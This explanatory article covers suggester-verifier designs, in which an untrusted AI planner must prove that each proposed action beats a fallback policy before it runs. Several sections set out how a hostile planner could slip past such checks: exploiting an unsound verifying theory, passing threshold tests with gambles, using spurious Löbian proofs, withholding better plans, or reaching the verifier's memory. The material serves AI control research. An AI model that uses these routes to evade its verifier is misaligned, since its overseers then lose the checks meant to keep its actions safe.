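# Verifiers and safe fallbacks for untrusted AI planners

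## Why an untrusted planner is made to act through a verifier

A suggester-verifier design prevents an artificial agent's most capable component, the planner, from acting directly. The planner can only propose actions, and it must supply a formal proof that each one meets a stated condition. A second, much simpler component, the verifier, checks the proof. The agent carries out the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, or if the planner returns nothing, the agent follows a default rule called the fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) named and formalized this design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, where they called the planner the "suggester".

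Designers want a planner that finds better plans than they could devise themselves, so they cannot check its plans by redoing the work. They also cannot vouch for the planner. Its aims may differ from the ones they meant to give it, or it may have the right aims but make a mistake somewhere in a long chain of reasoning. In either case, a bad plan can look much like an excellent one from the outside.

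Fallenstein and Soares borrow a standard from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted general AI to be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback policy provides the safety. It can be as simple as "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to wreck the world. Nobody knows how to write a simple rule that solves the world's worst problems, so the planner is meant to provide the benefit. Its builders choose one that they have some reason to hope will improve on the fallback, without having to trust it fully.

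The same reasoning applies to untrusted components that don't use AI. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, considers a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. He runs it beside Bubble Sort, which is slow but simple enough to be formally proved correct. The fast program can reorder the items on a list but cannot alter, add or delete any. When it finishes, a checker goes through the output once to see whether the items are in order. The system returns the list if they are, and sorts it with Bubble Sort if they are not or if a timer runs out first. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a human could take its place. The restriction on changing items is as important as the check, because the checker tests only order and would accept an empty list.

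Recent systems apply the same reasoning to AI planners. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) proves that its controller makes only feasible moves, whatever the source of the proposals. This holds because the controller applies a proposed action only if the verifier accepts it. If the verifier accepts no part of a proposal, the controller applies a trusted repair, which must also pass the verifier first. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) has a similar theorem for robots whose planner is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can hallucinate. The robot takes an irreversible action only when physical measurements support the action's preconditions, so a hallucinated belief cannot trigger one. Such a belief can still waste time, since the robot may try reversible actions based on false assumptions.

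Designers who use a verifier don't have to trust the planner, but they still have to trust the rest of the system, and both theorems depend on assumptions about it. The lunar robot's theorem assumes that telemetry updates the robot's picture of the world just before each check, and that nothing changes in between. The other theorem assumes that a repair exists whenever the controller rejects a proposal.

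### Finding a proof and checking one

The arrangement is useful only because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that, by definition, a machine can recognise a formal system's axioms and correct applications of its rules. A machine can therefore check any purported proof line by line and determine, without insight and in a finite number of steps, whether it is a proof.

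Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The crudest method is to generate all proofs in order of size until the right one appears, and *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) notes that this takes time exponential in the size of the proof. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^130 strings of length 100. A good planner does better because it in effect searches cleverly. But for theories that include a modest amount of arithmetic, provability is only semi-decidable, which means that an exhaustive search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but no algorithm can always tell when none exists. A verifier that had to find proofs itself might therefore run forever, whereas checking a proof always finishes. If the planner takes too long to find one, a timer like Sha's can hand control to the fallback policy.

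Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, measured how long it takes to check a proof that a program is safe. In their scheme, each untrusted program that is to run inside the core of an operating system comes with such a proof. Checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per program. Producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty, though they automated it for their test programs, which filter network traffic. Those programs were small and had no loops, so the figures are little help in estimating how long a proof about a plan's effects on the world would be, or how long it would take to check.

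A proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it or why. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, observes that anyone who tampers with the code or its proof either makes the check fail or ends up with code that is still safe. Similarly, a hostile planner cannot get an action past the verifier without a valid proof, but it can choose whichever action suits it best among those it has valid proofs for. Safety therefore depends heavily on the condition that the verifier enforces.

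### Policies, expected utility and formal theories

To state a condition worth proving, a designer must be able to describe what an agent does and how well it does it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation. For example, a warehouse robot might observe either a clear aisle or a blocked one, and be able to go on, stop or go round. "Go on when the aisle is clear, stop when it is blocked" is one of this robot's nine (3 × 3) possible policies.

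Utility measures how good an outcome is, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the aisle is blocked. Going round delivers the parcel nine times in ten (utility 1) and otherwise ends in a crash (utility 0), so its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Stopping always makes the delivery late (utility 0.6). In Fallenstein and Soares's version of the design, if stopping is the fallback action, a planner that proposes going round must prove that the expected utility of going round is at least that of stopping. They call a sentence of this form a target theorem, following Schmidhuber.

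Every such proof belongs to some particular formal theory, that is, a set of axioms together with rules of inference. A small theory of arithmetic might have the axioms x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) stands for the number after y. In this theory 1 + 1 = 2 has a three-line proof:

1. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), by the second axiom.
2. S(0) + 0 = S(0), by the first axiom.
3. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), by putting line 2 into line 1.

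A sentence is provable in a theory if some proof in that theory ends with it. A sentence that is unprovable in one theory may be provable in another. The planner must write its proofs in a particular theory, called the verifying theory. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A verifier would be useless if its theory were inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. Suppose the theory proves both A and not-A. A implies "A or B" for any B, and "A or B" together with not-A implies B. Since B could be the target theorem for driving the robot through a wall, the planner could have a valid proof of that theorem.

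The guarantee needs the verifying theory to be sound, not just consistent. A theory is sound if every sentence it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The standard example relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent formal theory that contains enough elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

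A consistent theory can still prove a falsehood. Mathematicians generally assume that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is consistent. If it is, it stays consistent when we add an axiom claiming that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Since proofs can be coded as numbers, this axiom can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, which states that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If adding it led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could prove the axiom's negation, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Yet the axiom is false, and the enlarged theory proves it in one line by citing it. No contradiction follows, because the theory never has to produce the number in question, even though it proves separately for 0, 1, 2 and every further number that it is not the one.

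A planner could exploit such a theory with a valid proof. Consider a program that searches through all the proofs of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. The enlarged theory proves that this program halts, so it also proves that a robot instructed to circle the warehouse until the program halts, and then park, will eventually park. The verifier accepts the proof because every step follows from the axioms, but the program never actually halts, so the robot circles forever.

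So designers need grounds outside the verifying theory for believing that it is sound, since the theory cannot prove even its own consistency. Gödel's theorem allows this because it limits only what a given theory can derive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, many theories can be convincingly proved consistent by other means. Such grounds may be enough for people who choose a theory once and build a machine around it. The problem is harder when the machine has to decide, inside its own theory, whether to trust a new machine that relies on the same theory.

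### Where the design came from

Engineers used arrangements like this well before anyone applied them to general AI. In fault-tolerant computing, a system with a recovery block checks a component's output before using it. In industrial control, the pressing concern was upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that never adopted a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had halted production. The usual safeguard, a set of computers that vote, did not help, because if engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the improvement, and if they upgrade a majority, a single bug can bring the system down. Their Simplex architecture lets a new and possibly faulty controller run while a simple, trusted one stands ready to take over.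 Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its complex main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a second controller, based on the well-tried control laws of the 747, can handle.

Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code added formal proofs but did not need a fallback policy or a measure of value. If a program's proof fails, the operating system does not run the program. A valid proof shows that the program follows the safety rules, such as which parts of memory it may access, but not whether running it is worthwhile.

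The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in 2003, introduced a utility requirement. It is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof search, once it has proved that the rewrite has higher utility than continuing unchanged. It therefore cannot make any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, however large.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, worked on related questions between 2013 and 2015. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of other agents much like themselves, and ran into the difficulty of trusting a machine that uses the same theory. A year later, Fallenstein and Soares put an untrusted planner behind a trusted check and tied the check to expected utility. They acknowledge a close debt to Schmidhuber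 but cite none of the engineering work, so they probably arrived at an arrangement like Simplex independently. In their model, an action includes both what the agent does to the outside world and the state in which it leaves itself, so a plan to replace the agent's own program needs a proof like any other proposal.

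## The suggester-verifier design and its guarantee

The formal version of the design takes what Fallenstein and Soares call a "myopic" view, in which the agent makes just one decision. The agent receives a single observation o from a finite set O and takes a single action a from a finite set A. Since both sets are finite, designers can number their members, so a sentence in a formal theory can refer to any observation or action by its number.

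Four things specify the agent:

- The expected utility function, EU. EU(o, a) is a number from 0 to 1, the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. This function holds essentially everything the agent assumes about its environment, along with what counts as a good outcome.
- The fallback policy, which assigns a default action, fallback(o), to every observation.
- The verifying theory, such as ZFC.
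- The planner, a deterministic algorithm that takes an observation and returns either an error value or an action a with a proof attached.

The attached proof has to end in the target theorem for the proposed action:

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

The target theorem must name the observation and the action explicitly. Otherwise a planner could propose "the best available action", which is trivially at least as good as the fallback, and the agent would have a valid proof without knowing which action to take.

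Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, writes EU(o, a) as E[U | O = o, do(A := a)]. This is the average utility, given that the agent has observed o, if an intervention (the "do") sets its action to a. Conditioning on the agent choosing a would not work, because the agent is deterministic and, after observing o, has zero probability of taking any action but one. An average over cases with probability zero is undefined, so without the "do" we couldn't compare the agent's choice with the alternatives.

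### What has to run and what only needs a definition

The planner and the fallback policy must be programs that a computer can execute, but EU only needs a definition in the language of set theory. Fallenstein and Soares do not assume that anyone ever calculates EU's value for a particular observation and action. The verifier doesn't calculate it either, because it only checks the lines of a proof.

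This helps the designers considerably, because expected utility, accurately defined, could take far too much computation to evaluate, or even be impossible to compute. Precise definitions of uncomputable things are common in this field. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that, under some assumptions, provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine could run it.

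A proof can compare two quantities even if nobody can calculate either of them. Let h be 1 if some program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever, and suppose nobody knows which. If going round a blocked aisle is worth 0.6 + 0.1h and stopping is worth 0.5 + 0.1h, the planner can prove that going round is at least as good without knowing h, because the unknown term is the same on both sides. In a more realistic case, the shared term might be the value of everything that happens after the delivery, provided those events are the same under both plans.

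Even a definition can take a lot of work. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, report on an attempt to build an agent of this kind for Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots can inspect, build, destroy and reprogram one another. The planner's proofs have to include a formal copy of Botworld and a utility function on Botworld games. Botworld is a toy with known rules, while a warehouse would need a formal description of the floor, robots, staff and customers.

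### The decision procedure

Kumar and Fallenstein write the agent as a short program that receives the observation and the default action as inputs. With the calculation of the default put in front, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It computes fallback(o), the default action for what it has observed.
2. It runs the planner on o and fallback(o) and obtains a proposed action a and a proof.
3. It checks whether the proof is a valid proof of EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)) in the verifying theory. If so, it executes a.
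4. If not, or if the planner returned the error value, it executes fallback(o).

In the 2014 definition, the planner receives only the observation. Kumar and Fallenstein also give it the default, which is the action it has to match or beat. This doesn't affect safety, and a planner with a copy of the fallback program could compute the default itself.

Their verifier takes the observation, the default, the proposed action and the proof. It uses the first three to write out the target theorem, then compares that theorem with the last line of the proof. If it checked only that every line followed from earlier ones, the planner could submit a valid proof of some other theorem, such as 1 + 1 = 2. More plausibly, the planner could mistakenly reuse a proof that going straight on is safe when the aisle is clear, even though the aisle is now blocked.

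### The guarantee and its premises

Whatever the agent observes, the action it takes has at least as much expected utility as the fallback action. This guarantee rests on five premises:

1. Every target theorem that the verifying theory proves is true.
2. The checker accepts a proposal only if the attached proof is a valid proof, in the verifying theory, of the target theorem for that proposal.
3. EU describes the world and the designers' values correctly.
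4. The planner affects the world only through its proposal.
5. The planner halts, or a timer stops it.

Fallenstein and Soares state only the first of these outright. The others are implicit in how they define the agent.

The proof goes by cases. Suppose the agent has observed o. The planner's run ends (premise 5), so the agent reaches the check and then executes either the default action or the proposed one.

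- If it executes fallback(o), it does exactly as well as the fallback, because it has done the same thing.
- If it executes a proposed action a, the checker must have accepted the proof. The verifying theory therefore proves EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)) (premise 2), and so this inequality is true (premise 1).

In both cases the executed action scores at least as high on EU as the default. The real expected outcome is also at least as good as the default's, because EU gives the real expected utilities (premise 3) and the planner has done nothing else (premise 4).

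Because the inequality holds for each observation, it also holds on average over the agent's possible observations, whatever their probabilities. It does not automatically extend to a series of decisions, because one action can change what the fallback can achieve later.

The proof assumes nothing about the planner's aims or abilities, so it covers a hostile planner as well as a careless one. The similar theorem in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* also holds however inaccurate the system's learned value estimates are, because its proof does not use them.

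Two of the premises are weaker than they may seem. The verifying theory could contain a false theorem about some remote part of mathematics, as long as nobody could use it to derive a false target theorem. The checker must not accept invalid proofs, but it may reject valid ones, because the agent then misses a good plan but is still as well off as with its fallback. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) uses the same asymmetry. It describes a system in which verified checkers examine a certificate for each answer that an untrusted solver gives to a program-verification tool. The step that matches questions to solver runs doesn't need to be trusted, because "a wrong pairing can only make a check fail".

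The premise about EU is a much stronger assumption. The model allows a probability distribution over environments, so the designers don't need to know what will happen, but the probabilities have to be right. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is not a good tool for reasoning about the physical environment. They use it partly because it suits reasoning about the source code of an agent's later versions, and partly because they expect many of their results to have counterparts in frameworks without formal proofs. The proof checker cannot help if EU is wrong. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* has a smaller version of this problem, because its certificates show that the solver answered a query correctly but not that the verification tool produced a query with the intended meaning. A further proof can cover part of that gap, since the query comes from a program whose behaviour has a formal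 description, whereas the world has no such description.

The mathematics assumes the restriction on how the planner affects the world, so it is easy to overlook. *Embedded Agency* calls agents like AIXI "dualistic", meaning they exist outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways. A real planner runs on a computer inside the warehouse. If it can reach the motor controls or the verifier's memory, it can act before the verifier has checked anything. In Sha's sorting example, the ban on altering list items served the same purpose as this restriction.

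Kumar and Fallenstein's program illustrates what this premise involves in practice. They splice the planner's code into the agent's own program, because a formally verified way of running separate code on demand was still a research problem. Someone then has to show that the planner's code leaves the stored default and the verifier alone. The argument takes a few lines on paper, but by 2017 they had only a partial machine-checked proof that their suggester-verifier program was correct. They estimated that a complete self-improving Botworld agent, which is more ambitious than a single decision, would take about 4 person-years on top of the more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools.

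A timer deals with planners that never finish, but it also delays the fallback action. If a robot has one second to brake and the timer allows the planner five, braking when the timer runs out is less useful than braking when the robot saw the obstacle. The guarantee compares the agent with a fallback that acts after the wait, and EU has to take the wait into account. The 2014 model doesn't represent time passing within a decision, and Fallenstein and Soares say the Gödel machine is somewhat more realistic than their model, partly because it avoids such "big discrete timesteps".

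### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse robot's battery runs low while it is carrying a parcel. Its fallback policy is to drive to the charger and deliver the parcel afterwards. The delivery is then always late, and its utility is 0.50. Here is what happens with three different proposals:

| Proposal | Expected utility | Attached proof | What the robot does | Expected utility obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
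| Deliver first, at low speed | 0.62 | Valid | Carries out the proposal | 0.62 |
| Hand the parcel to another robot | 0.90 | None | Falls back | 0.50 |
| Take the steep ramp | 0.10 | Flawed | Falls back | 0.50 |

If the robot delivers at low speed, it arrives seven times in ten (utility 0.8). Otherwise its battery dies in an aisle and a worker has to fetch it (utility 0.2). The expected utility (EU) is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The planner derives this figure and the fallback's 0.50 from the definition of EU, and concludes that 0.62 ≥ 0.50. The verifier finds no errors, and the robot sets off.

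Handing the parcel over would be much better, but a proof would have to cover every state the other robot's program might be in, and the planner runs out of time. The verifier rejects any unproved plan, however good, so the robot goes to the charger and loses 0.40 of expected utility.

On the ramp, the robot tips over nine times in ten (utility 0) and otherwise delivers the parcel quickly (utility 1), so the expected utility is 0.10. In its proof, the planner swaps the two probabilities and gets 0.90. The line with the swapped probabilities is neither an axiom nor a consequence of earlier lines, so the check fails. The planner couldn't find a valid proof with more effort, because the target theorem for the ramp is false and a sound theory contains no proof of it.

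### What the guarantee does not promise

The robot in the example gets at most 0.62, although a plan worth 0.90 exists. Even among plans with proofs, the planner can propose a mediocre one and withhold a better one. Soares uses the term "meliorizing" for agents of this type, which look for something better than the fallback rather than the best available action.

The guarantee also does not ensure any improvement. A planner that always returns the error value leaves the robot with exactly 0.50. So does a planner that proposes the fallback action itself, for which the target theorem is trivial because every number is at least as large as itself. Soares describes the target theorem as requiring "more expected utility" than the fallback, but his formula uses the same ≥ as the 2014 definition, so ties pass. If designers required a strict inequality, every accepted proposal would improve expected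 utility, but the planner might still never produce a proposal that passes.

A single decision can also turn out worse than the fallback would have. The robot that sets off at low speed gets stranded three times in ten and ends up with 0.2, when it could have had a certain 0.50 at the charger. The verifier hasn't failed in that case, because the target theorem compares averages and setting off at low speed had the better average.

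### Which part supplies the safety and which the benefit

Fallenstein and Soares borrow their standard from Goertzel's *GOLEM* (2014), and Goertzel also wanted AI systems to be massively intelligent and self-improving. He proposes GOLEM as a structure that can be built around many different AI systems, and argues informally that it may preserve their initial goals as their intelligence grows.

Whether the system is "probably beneficial" depends on the planner, and no theorem supports that part of the claim. Designers have to judge whether the planner is likely to find good plans and prove them, based on tests or on what they know about how it works. Since the guarantee holds for any planner, they can replace one with another without redoing the safety argument.

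*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. A "proposer", which may be a human, a language model or a search procedure, supplies evidence to a small trusted "gate". Amin traces the pattern to LCF, a 1970s program for doing proofs by machine, and applies it to changes in the interpreter that runs a programming language. One change let a number act as a function that multiplies, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The gate accepted this change because of a proof that it only added to what the language could already do. The gate rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, for which no such proof exists. A rejected change leaves the interpreter as it was, so the fallback is in effect to do nothing. This design is not enough for an agent that rewrites its own verifier.

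The verifier and the fallback policy provide the "almost certainly not destructive" part of the guarantee. It is only "almost" certain partly because its premises could be false. If designers are 99% sure of each of the five premises, they can be at least 95% sure that all of them hold. If one fails, there may be no limit to the harm, especially if the planner is searching for a premise that fails.

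Another part comes from the expected-utility test itself, and Fallenstein and Soares do not discuss it. Suppose that destruction has utility 0 and that a plan leads to it with probability p. Since no outcome is worth more than 1, the plan's expected utility is at most 1 − p. If the fallback is worth 0.50, a plan can pass only if p is at most 0.50, which is a very weak limit. A plan with a 40% chance of destruction would pass if everything went perfectly the rest of the time. But if "do nothing" is worth 0.999 on the designers' scale, p can be at most 0.001. The design therefore delivers "almost certainly not destructive" only if the utility scale puts the fallback very close to the top, or if the verifier also limits the probability of destruction directly.

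## Which test the verifier applies, and what repeated tests guarantee

Designers who want to rule out plans with a large chance of destruction can change what the planner has to prove. The verifier could apply any of three tests:

- A safety test sets a fixed limit on harm, such as "the chance of a crash is at most 1%". It ignores how useful the plan is.
- A threshold test sets a fixed minimum for expected utility, such as EU(o, a) ≥ 0.25. Settling for any action that clears a fixed bar is known as satisficing.
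- A comparison test requires at least as much expected utility as the fallback action has after the same observation. This is the meliorizing test that Fallenstein and Soares use.

### Safety tests and shielding

Most of the practical work on safety tests comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Such a learner will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield, a component that overrides those actions. Designers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. An algorithm then builds the shield from that requirement and a simplified model of the environment. Like a verifier, the shield doesn't depend on the inner workings of the system it checks. In the paper's experiments, shielded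 learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned better. The main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, explain why the classical shield works. In each state, the shield allows the agent's chosen action if it leads only to states from which the agent can still avoid every bad state, and otherwise substitutes an allowed action. An agent that starts in a safe state therefore never reaches a bad one, even though the shield checks only one action at a time. The shield also never interferes with an agent that already avoids every bad state.

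The learner doesn't have to supply a proof, because the shield's builders calculate the risks in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that does this for every action in every state of a model. In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery grid beside a pool of lava. With shields that limited the risk to 0.01 or 0.001, it earned high rewards early in training and broke the safety rule only a few times. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

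The reward trained these learners to do the task, so the shield only had to remove dangerous actions. An untrusted planner, however, may not be optimizing for the task at all.

### What a hostile planner can get past each test

Suppose a warehouse robot's fallback is worth 0.50 and its planner can prove the crash risk and expected utility of four plans. The safety test allows a crash risk of at most 1%, and the threshold is 0.25.

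| Plan | Crash risk | Expected utility | Safety test | Threshold test | Comparison test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel at once | 1% | 0.80 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Deliver it at the end of the day | 1% | 0.30 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Circle the warehouse with it all day | 1% | 0.05 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Take a short cut at full speed | 30% | 0.63 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

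Under the safety test, a hostile planner can make the robot circle all day, which is almost worthless but no more likely to end in a crash than an ordinary delivery. Under the threshold test, it can make the robot deliver late, which is worth 0.30. The comparison accepts only the plan worth 0.80 out of the three that meet the harm limit.

Raising the threshold to 0.50 would exclude the late delivery too, but the fallback's value changes with the situation. When the fallback is worth 0.90, the planner could still use a plan worth 0.40 less. The same threshold would reject a plan worth 0.45 when the battery is nearly flat and the fallback is worth only 0.10, even though the plan would be a large improvement. The verifier must also prove that a plan's absolute value meets the threshold, so it has to account for unknown quantities that would cancel out if it compared the plan with the fallback.

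Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a stranger way to meet a threshold. Their agent must reach an expected utility of 2 × 10^15 and has found an action worth 10^16. It could take that action with probability 30%, do nothing with probability 60%, and destroy 10^16 units of utility with probability 10%. The expected utility is then 3 × 10^15 − 10^15 = 2 × 10^15, which exactly meets the threshold.

The comparison test has a milder form of this weakness. If the planner may propose a gamble, it can have the robot deliver at once with probability 60% and circle all day with probability 40%. The expected utility is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50, which equals the fallback's, so the gamble passes. The test would reject any gamble with a lower expected utility.

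Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, calls satisficing "too weak" and the Gödel machine's rule for replacing one plan with another "underspecified". Such a rule leaves open which improvement to accept. In an example from the paper, an agent meant to save humanity from an asteroid starts from the default of doing nothing. It then finds a plan that would save 1,000 people and shut the agent down. The plan is better than doing nothing, so the agent adopts it and loses the chance to save billions.

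Designers can require proof that a plan passes both the harm limit and the comparison. In the table, only the immediate delivery passes both. The robot's crash risk then stays within 1% as long as the fallback also meets the limit, because the robot uses the fallback whenever no plan passes. The harm limit protects against a utility scale that gives harm too little weight. However, the planner needs two proofs, and the robot will reject a good plan if the planner can't prove that its crash risk is within the limit.

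A planner might also try to pass by leaving out evidence. A comment under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* objects that separating planner from verifier won't work for expected utility, because probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a true fact never invalidates a proof, so a planner that hides facts only makes its own job harder. But a new fact can lower a plan's expected utility, as when a fast route turns out to have a wet floor. If the planner could choose which facts went into the calculation, it could omit the wet floor and prove that the route has a high expected utility on an average dry day.

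The design blocks this particular trick because the verifier itself writes the whole observation into the target theorem. If the sensors have reported the wet floor, a proof that ignores it does not prove the target theorem.

### The value of the action not taken

The comparison test compares a proposed action with the fallback action, but the robot will take only one of them. One side of the inequality therefore describes an action the robot does not take, and defining that side carelessly can invalidate the test.

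In logic, an ordinary "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. "If the robot goes to the charger, its utility is 0" is true of every robot that doesn't go to the charger, however useful going there would have been.

*Embedded Agency* uses the five-and-ten problem to show the damage this can do. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to maximize money. The agent and its world are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's code. The world program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes 5, it gets x, and if it takes 10, it gets y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10.

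Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the 5, even though it seems obvious that it would take the 10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it, and since 5 is more than 0, it will take the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
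3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by reasoning about its own code.
4. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. The logic is valid, but P is true only because the agent acts on it. A sound theory and a flawless proof checker therefore don't protect against spurious proofs.

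A hostile planner could exploit a verifier whose target theorem used this kind of "if". Suppose the verifier lets the robot circle all day when given a proof of "if the robot circles, its utility is 0.05, and if it falls back, its utility is 0". The planner searches for that proof and submits it as soon as it finds it. The four steps apply again, with circling in place of the 5, so the proof exists. The verifier accepts it and the robot circles, although the fallback would have been worth 0.50.

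Fallenstein and Soares avoid this problem by making expected utility a function of the action. EU(o, fallback(o)) is 0.50 whether or not the robot falls back, so the robot's choice cannot make "0.05 ≥ 0.50" true.

Soares obtains such a function from a causal graph, a diagram in which each node's value depends on the nodes that feed into it. The agent is one of the nodes. The intervention do(A := a) disconnects that node from the agent's program, sets it to a, and leaves the rules for all other nodes unchanged. One can also get the same result by writing the world as a program with a hole where the agent's action belongs and filling the hole with each action in turn. In the five-and-ten problem, filling it with "take the 10" gives 10, whatever the agent actually does.

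Ordinary conditional probabilities can misjudge an action even when every action has some chance of happening. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Its average result "given that it goes right" is the result of a damaged machine, so going right looks terrible, and the agent may keep going left for that reason alone. A warehouse robot that falls back only when a part is failing would underrate its fallback in the same way, making the comparison too easy to pass. An intervention avoids this by evaluating the fallback as carried out by a working robot.

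Someone still has to decide where to cut the hole. *Embedded Agency* describes this as most of the work, and it is harder when the world contains copies of the agent. Suppose two robots running the same program meet head-on in a narrow aisle, and both would normally stop. If an intervention changes only one robot's action, continuing appears safe because the other robot stays put, but if it changes both, they crash. The verifier can't determine which intervention is right, because that choice is part of the definition of EU.

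### From one decision to a whole run

The guarantee for a single decision extends to a whole run if the test counts an action's effect on what the fallback can achieve later. The planner must prove that taking the proposed action now and then following the fallback policy is worth at least as much as following the fallback policy from now on. The guarantee for the whole run then follows from the policy improvement theorem in reinforcement learning.

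Take a run of N steps. Each step earns a reward, and the utility of the run is the total. The state s includes everything that can affect what happens next, such as the robot's position and the planner's memory. Three quantities are needed:

- V_t(s) is the expected reward from step t to the end if the fallback policy acts at every step.
- Q_t(s, a) is the expected reward from step t to the end if the robot takes action a at step t and the fallback policy acts after that.
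- J_t(s) is the expected reward from step t to the end that the robot really gets, with its planner and verifier at work throughout.

The verifier accepts an action a only with a proof that Q_t(s, a) ≥ V_t(s). The fallback action needs no proof, because the two sides are equal when a is the fallback action. So every action the robot executes satisfies the inequality, assuming as before that the proved theorems are true.

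The claim is that J_t(s) ≥ V_t(s) in every state and at every step. The proof works backwards from the end.

At the last step, nothing follows the executed action a, so J_N(s) = Q_N(s, a), which is at least V_N(s).

If the claim holds from step t + 1 onwards, it also holds at step t. When the robot executes a, its immediate reward and next-state probabilities are the same as in the definition of Q_t(s, a). After that, Q_t(s, a) assumes that the fallback policy takes over, while the real robot continues with its planner and verifier. By assumption, the real robot does at least as well as the fallback from every next state. Therefore J_t(s) ≥ Q_t(s, a) ≥ V_t(s), and repeating the argument extends the claim back to step 1.

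This test is easier for the planner to pass because a proof at step t can ignore everything the planner may propose later. Fallenstein and Soares also consider a design in which the policy that takes over afterwards is itself a suggester-verifier agent. That design is essentially a Gödel machine, and they expect the planner to have great difficulty ever proving its target theorem.

For example, a robot starts a shift of three one-hour steps with a low battery. Its fallback policy is to carry one parcel at a time, which earns 0.20 an hour on a low battery, or 0.60 over the shift.

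| Hour | Proposal | Reward this hour | Fallback's reward in later hours | Q | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge the battery | 0 | 0.35 + 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Accepted |
| 2 | Carry two parcels at a time | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Accepted |
| 3 | None | 0.30 | None left | 0.30 | 0.30 | Falls back |

The robot earns 0 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75, which is 0.15 more than the fallback would have earned from the start. This 0.15 is also the sum of the margins by which its actions passed the test, which were 0.10 in the first hour, 0.05 in the second and 0 in the third. In general, the expected gain over a whole run equals the expected sum of these margins, so on average, later accepted plans do not undo an earlier gain.

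A test of immediate reward gives no such guarantee. It would reject charging, which earns 0 in the first hour against the fallback's 0.20. It would accept driving at full speed, which earns 0.30 in the first hour but drains the battery. The robot then stands still for two hours and keeps passing the test, because with a flat battery the fallback would earn nothing either. It finishes with 0.30, half of what the fallback alone would have earned. The proper test rejects full speed at the start, since Q is 0.30 and V is 0.60.

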